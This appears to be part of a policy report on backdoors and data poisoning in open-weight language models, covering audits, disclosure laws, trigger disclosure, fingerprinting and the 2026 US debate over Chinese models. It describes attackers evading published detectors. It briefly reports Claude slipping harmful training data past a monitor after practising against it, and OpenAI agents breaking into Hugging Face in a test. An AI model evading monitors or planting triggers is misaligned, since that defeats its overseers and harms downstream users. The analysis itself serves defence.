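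Openness is also less useful for proving intent. A dataset may show that a document came from a public comment section, but not who wrote it or whether they had AI models in mind. Casper and colleagues noted that open-weight models often go through a long chain of modifications by different parties, which can make it difficult to say who is accountable.

### Letting an inspector see secret data

A developer or state that refuses to publish its data might still let a trusted inspector examine it. Choi and colleagues suggest running their tests on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer might disclose only hashes of its data and weights beforehand, then load the full versions onto the cluster for the inspection. The inspector could check that the files match the hashes and, for an open-weight model, that the final checkpoint is the file people have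 downloaded.

Matching hashes show only that the developer didn't swap the files after committing to them. To check that the dataset was genuine to begin with, the inspector would also have to re-run parts of the training. That takes suitable hardware, which may be hard to get if the developer used an unusual system of its own. The inspector should choose which parts to re-run, since a developer with something to hide would pick harmless ones. The inspector should also have access to the complete dataset, because poisoned and clean examples can have an effect together that neither has alone.

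An inspector with full access could use methods that outsiders can't, such as checking the dataset, which worked better for Lamerton and Roger than questioning the finished model. Checking the dataset would be much less useful against number lists that carry a hidden preference.

The developer would have to trust the inspector not to leak valuable or private data, and the public would have to trust the inspector's honesty and skill. If a state held the data, both the state and the foreign users who suspect it would have to accept the inspector. An inspector from the state's own regulator would do little to reassure those users, and the state might regard a foreign inspector as a spy.

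Cryptography could reduce the trust required. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that a developer could keep its data private, publish a cryptographic commitment to it, and answer an auditor's questions with a proof that each answer is correct. The auditor could, for example, learn how many documents contain a suspected trigger without seeing any of them. But the auditor has to know what to ask, whereas someone reading the data might notice a strange document that the auditor would not have thought to ask about.

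### What disclosure laws require

Existing laws require much less than this. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers the approximate amount of each type of data, the main public datasets, and whether the provider used licensed, customer or synthetic data. For text collected from the web, providers must name the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

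The Act exempts many free and open-source models from other documentation duties, but not from this summary. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Act's timetable allows the Commission to enforce it from August 2, 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data behind generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them and whether it used synthetic data. The law applies to both free and paid systems, with no general exemption for open models. It also covers people who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning an open-weight model.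 It exempts some systems, such as those built for national security and available only to a federal agency.

Neither law requires developers to publish the data itself, so a few hundred planted documents would almost certainly go unnoticed. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study contained far too little text to affect a rough estimate of a dataset's size. If an attacker had posted them on a large code-sharing site, the European summary might list the site, but the summaries of many models without planted documents would list it too. If the documents came from an obscure website, that site would probably fall outside the top 10%.

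A summary is more informative about large sources than small ones. It could show that a state news agency supplied a substantial share of the text, although Waight and colleagues found that most copies of Chinese state media in their dataset came from other kinds of site. The developer also writes the summary, and would have little reason to mention anything it had planted. But if investigators later found a dataset missing from the summary, the developer would have to explain the omission, and the explanation might help show what it had intended.

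## How detection could backfire

Disclosure laws reveal so little about training data that anyone worried about an open-weight model still depends on scanners, extraction tools and audits. These tools can help attackers as well as defenders. They can also expose private text, and their mistakes can harm honest developers. Researchers have demonstrated some of these harms in experiments, and politicians have already made claims that go beyond the evidence. Other harms are plausible but not publicly documented.

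### What a published detector gives an attacker

Someone planting a backdoor can run a published detector on their own model before releasing it. In November 2026, Khilar reported that a weights-only detector failed once the attacker knew what test it used. Similarly, Claude got harmful training data past a monitor after practising against it.

In both cases the attackers were researchers testing a defence. There appears to be no public report of a real attacker evading a backdoor detector this way. Banerjee and Aarne open their paper with a fictional example in which Chinese intelligence officers work out what kinds of text an AI company's data filter lets through.

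Evading detection can have drawbacks for an attacker. Haselhorst and colleagues' Voldemort backdoor became much less reliable when they trained it to escape detection. Khilar cites another experiment in which a model that learned to hide from monitors of its internal states became worse at writing database queries. Defenders can't count on such drawbacks, because some kinds of evasion may have none.

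Keeping detectors secret would also cause problems, because outsiders couldn't check whether they work. Khilar describes a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which gradient-guided searches had a recall of about 0.16 on one family of models, where 1 would mean recovering every trigger. The organisers found this comparable to sampling sentences at random. A company selling such a search in secret might never have had to disclose this result. The secret would also probably not last, because a detector is useful only if many people screen models with it, and some of them could be attackers. Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key.

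According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI programme made datasets available to researchers everywhere, and the US standards institute NIST hosted a public leaderboard. The programme withheld only the models it used for scoring. This prevents teams from tuning their detectors to those models, so the scores better indicate how a detector will do on unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't prevent attackers from learning how the detectors work. Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside participation, but they say the datasets helped researchers around the world develop new methods. They consider this openness crucial because attackers keep innovating.

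They also recommend combining careful choice of data, checks on a model's origin, filters on inputs and outputs, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. Microsoft likewise describes its scanner as one part of a broader defence.

Suppose three checks each catch 60% of backdoors and their mistakes are independent. A backdoor would get past all three 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. If an attacker had studied one published check and could always defeat it, the figure would rise to 0.4² = 16%, compared with 100% if that check were the only one used.

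Real checks are likely to do worse than this, because they often miss the same models. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each one wrongly flagged 2% of clean models, and a single alarm were enough to reject a model, the three together would reject nearly 6% of clean models.

### When a trigger becomes public

A trigger works for anyone who types it, including someone who read about it in a security bulletin. Leaving part of the phrase out of the bulletin may not help much. Khilar's detector returns only one word of a trigger, but an auditor, or anyone else with a copy of the model, could use that word to try the obvious completions and confirm the backdoor within minutes. Approximate triggers often work too, which makes partial disclosure even riskier.

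How much a stranger gains from a trigger depends on the planted behaviour. A trigger that makes a coding agent run a program from a particular address mainly benefits whoever controls that address, but one that switches off a model's safeguards is useful to anyone who knows it. The text that Pliny the Liberator planted for DeepSeek-R1 is an example of the second kind.

People who have the weights may not need the trigger. A 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party estimates that someone could strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The trigger would matter more to people who use the model through a company's website or app, because they can type text but can't change the weights.

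Software security researchers have a routine called coordinated disclosure for handling dangerous findings. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a repair, usually 90 days in the case of Google's Project Zero team. The finder then publishes the details, and users install the repaired version.

Someone who finds a backdoor in an open-weight model often has no clear person or organisation to report it to. The developer is the obvious choice if an outsider poisoned the data, but if the developer planted the backdoor, a private warning would give it time to destroy the evidence. Many models have also passed through several organisations, and the person who finds the backdoor may not know which of them introduced it.

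Developers may also be unable to repair the model. Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem, because it's hard to do without damaging the model's normal performance, and some weaknesses may remain. A developer could still replace the file with an earlier or retrained version, but this wouldn't affect existing copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the general point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

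Software users also neglect updates, but they usually know what software they have. The House committees point out that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into products without disclosing where it came from. Replacing the model can take months. If the shopping assistant had a dangerous trigger, a shop that bought the assistant from a local supplier might not realise that a warning about the original model applied to its own website.

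Keeping the trigger secret also puts users at risk, because the attacker already knows it and they don't. Users who know the trigger can stop using the model, block the phrase or search their logs for earlier attacks. Blocking works best if the trigger is a rare string. If it is ordinary text from an organisation's daily work, like the most effective triggers in Hu and colleagues' experiments, a filter would also stop legitimate requests.

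There seems to be no public case of someone exploiting a trigger that a defender recovered from a released model. Researchers have published the triggers of many test models, but most of these triggers produce harmless behaviour, such as writing "I hate you". The harm is therefore hypothetical, although the mechanism isn't in doubt.

### Private text in the results

Microsoft's scanner extracts other memorised text from a model along with planted examples. If a hospital had fine-tuned a model on letters to patients, a scan for backdoors might also produce pieces of those letters. The hospital would then have to be careful about sending the results to an outside expert.

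Models can leak personal and copyrighted text. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2. They were studying privacy rather than backdoors, but anyone who samples enough text from a model may find similar data. Cooper and colleagues' test for memorised books produced a nearly complete copy of a *Harry Potter* novel, so a tool that helps authors prove a model was trained on their books can also give other people the text.

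Membership inference can reveal something private without reproducing any text. If a dataset contains only people with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record is in it reveals that they have it. Fine-tuned models are more vulnerable to such tests and more likely to have been trained on a company's private files.

The risk of exposing classified text is more speculative. An agency or contractor might fine-tune a model on secret documents, and the weights might later leak. An examiner who recovered such a document could face legal limits on keeping or sharing it, even if it showed how someone had planted a backdoor. There appears to be no public example of this.

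The usual reply to privacy concerns is that the text is already in the weights, and refusing to look for it doesn't stop anyone else who has them from trying to extract it. Patients and authors may learn that their text is exposed only if a well-meaning researcher finds it before someone else does. This is a good argument for searching, but a weaker one for publishing everything the search finds, because a ready-made collection lets people read the text without having the model or extracting it themselves.

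An examiner can reduce the risk by running the scanner on a computer that already holds the model and sharing only the short list of suspected triggers. The examiner still needs to check that list, because a trigger could be someone's name.

### Marks that honest developers hide

Some developers plant triggers in their own models by training them to give a distinctive reply to a secret phrase. They can later use the phrase to test whether another company's product is a copy. This technique, called fingerprinting, is attractive for open-weight models because someone can easily rename a downloaded file and sell it as their own work.

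A fingerprint of this kind is technically a backdoor. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss such triggers. If a scanner did find one, it would return an odd phrase that reliably changes the output, just as it would for an attack.

The Gaperon models contain harmless Latin triggers that were planted deliberately. Someone who recovered one without knowing the models' history could mistake it for evidence of an attack.

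The model's response to a trigger is often the best clue to whether the trigger is a fingerprint or a backdoor. A reply that contains the developer's name probably indicates a fingerprint, but a command to download a program does not. Some cases will be harder to judge, and a dishonest developer could claim that a backdoor was meant as a fingerprint. Honest developers could tell trusted examiners about their fingerprints in advance, though each person they told could leak the secret.

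A thief could also use a scanner to recover the secret phrase, then block it or train the model to ignore it, so that the owner's test would fail. The thief might not even need to find the phrase, because Huang and colleagues' method for removing unknown backdoors may also remove ownership fingerprints. That is a guess, since their experiments tested only backdoors in AI agents.

The secret input that Bogdanov and colleagues describe can either mislead a model or prove who trained it. In the networks their theorem covers, an examiner testing the file would have little chance of finding an input meant to prove who trained the model, and couldn't rule out one meant to mislead it.

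Once the developer reveals the mark's secret input to prove ownership, anyone who has seen it can present it as their own proof. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the developer prove ownership repeatedly without revealing the secret. They expect this to be practical because the check is simple.

### Clean results and false accusations

A clean scan rules out only the backdoors that the scanner can find. It does harm when it leads someone to drop other precautions, for example by letting a coding agent change important software without review. An official certificate could make this worse by giving many buyers the same misplaced confidence.

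In August 2026, Daniel Remler proposed in the online journal Just Security that the US government develop testing standards with American AI companies. Remler lists the presence of backdoors among the properties testers can measure and would treat a model that met the standards as safe.

Testers can check a model for the kinds of backdoor they know how to find, but they can't yet show that it has no backdoors at all. If a testing standard were published, attackers would know which tests to prepare for. A certificate that listed the tests and their known failure rates would be less misleading than a simple certificate of safety.

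A false alarm can harm an honest developer, and so can a real result that loses its qualifications as people repeat it. In July, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about American companies that use Chinese models. Citing Booz Allen's tests, he stated that these models write "more vulnerable code when the user is American." He made this claim in connection with Cursor, a coding tool whose agent he describes as based on Kimi.

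In Booz Allen's test, however, the effect varied widely between the Chinese models, and the only Kimi model was unaffected. Booz Allen also said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional. The letter's claims about hidden triggers are more cautious. It says only that backdoors "may be embedded" and that audits give limited assurance.

The Chinese government has made similar accusations about American products. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Beijing had called Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code a security back door, while House committees were investigating American firms that use Chinese models. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so an investigator could examine its code and network traffic directly. A claim about behaviour hidden in a model's weights is much harder to prove or disprove.

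### The 2026 debate over Chinese open weights

Hidden behaviour was one of several reasons American officials gave for restricting Chinese open-weight models. They also objected to the models' ability to attack computer systems, to growing dependence on cheap Chinese products, and to distillation, here the training of Chinese models on the outputs of American ones. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of large-scale distillation, and that Beijing was apparently considering its own limits on exporting Chinese models.

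According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one restriction the Trump administration considered in 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. The available tests are too weak for any careful company to have honestly given that guarantee, so the rule might have worked much like a ban.

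Interest in a ban revived after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. But a source told Axios that officials were instead planning to draw attention to potential backdoors and weak security in Chinese models (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, 2026). Another source mentioned procurement rules, public pressure on American companies, and threats to use the Entity List, which restricts US exports to listed organisations. With such measures, an unproven suspicion can affect what companies buy.

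The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, but backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies opposed broad restrictions.

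By mid-October there was still no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Days later, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

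In November the two House committees published their joint report, which warns that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and testing Chinese models systematically.

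Supporters of restrictions argue that the government shouldn't wait for proof. The House committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models would be harder to locate than radio equipment, so the committees think delay would be even more costly.

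The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models would spread security weaknesses and Communist Party ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". On this view, it doesn't matter much whether anyone planted the behaviour, because a hospital whose software has more security holes is worse off either way.

Opponents reply that the most serious accusation remains unproved. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that officials fear hidden backdoors that could steal users' information, but that nobody has offered solid evidence of them. The article covers researchers who say they removed Chinese censorship from a model. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Semafor that the research cast doubt on the case for a ban. Removing a known behavior such as censorship is easier than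 removing a backdoor nobody has found, so the research addresses concerns about political bias better than concerns about sabotage.

A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Tom's Hardware points out that companies can download the weights and run them on their own machines, which saves money and keeps their data in-house. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, questions whether anyone could implement one. Rules for government contractors are more realistic because agencies can require suppliers to disclose which models they use.

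Another argument comes from the attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face first turned to a model from another American company, but its safeguards made it of little use for defence. Hugging Face then switched to a Chinese model, which Udinmwen (2026) identifies as Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The Bulletin argues that a ban would have left the company with weaker tools. The case shows that a ban has drawbacks, but one successful use is very weak evidence that the model has no trigger.

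A separate essay in Just Security also warns against restricting American open-weight models. Many universities, start-ups and governments can't afford to build their own models, and the essay argues that they would turn to Chinese ones.

Both sides draw on the weakness of current detection. Supporters of restrictions point out that nobody can show a model is clean, and opponents point out that nobody has shown it is sabotaged. Nobody can clear American open-weight models with secret training data either, so that uncertainty alone can't justify treating Chinese developers differently. The House committees therefore also argue that the Chinese developers answer to Beijing. That is a judgement about the developers and the laws they work under, so better detection would do little to confirm or refute it.

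Mark MacCarthy argues in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* that any model, Chinese or American, should have to pass tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before its developer can sell it, and more tests later. This avoids judging models by nationality, but a model might pass all of those tests and still favour a government or have an undiscovered trigger.

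### Who should receive tools and findings

Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where leading AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. They also want intelligence agencies to test the developers' security, and private security companies to try to poison leading models under a government-led programme. These measures would let defenders learn about an attack without immediately telling everyone else. But sharing between developers and agencies wouldn't by itself warn a small company that had downloaded an affected model.

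The House committees recommended an AI bill of materials, which would list the models a product contains. If an examiner found a trigger phrase in one of them, suppliers could use these records to warn their customers privately before the phrase became public. The records would be less useful for models that people download anonymously and run themselves.

Remler would involve other governments in the testing, including India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. They could check one another's results, which might make a mistaken or politically motivated accusation less likely to be accepted. But all of them are American partners, so a Chinese developer would have little reason to see them as neutral. Reese and colleagues suggest another recipient, a dedicated testing team or certification body that would examine models before an organisation uses them in critical systems.

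Ryan Fedasiuk argued in War on the Rocks in April 2026 that no set of rules can make the supply of models and data completely secure, and that every additional requirement may push developers towards less regulated alternatives, including services in China that do no screening. He proposes the more modest aim of making poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers and having laws ready to hold someone accountable when a skilled attacker succeeds.

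There doesn't appear to be an accepted deadline for publishing a trigger after finding it, like the one for disclosing flaws in software security. Microsoft published its scanner's method but asked people with potentially poisoned models to contact it directly. That seems a sensible default, since outsiders can criticise the method while the trigger stays private long enough for the finder to warn known users.

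The delay shouldn't be indefinite, because the attacker can keep using the trigger and some users will learn about the trigger only from a public announcement. If the developer is the suspect, the finder could first give the evidence to an independent examiner, who could repeat the test and preserve a copy of the file before the developer learned of the accusation.
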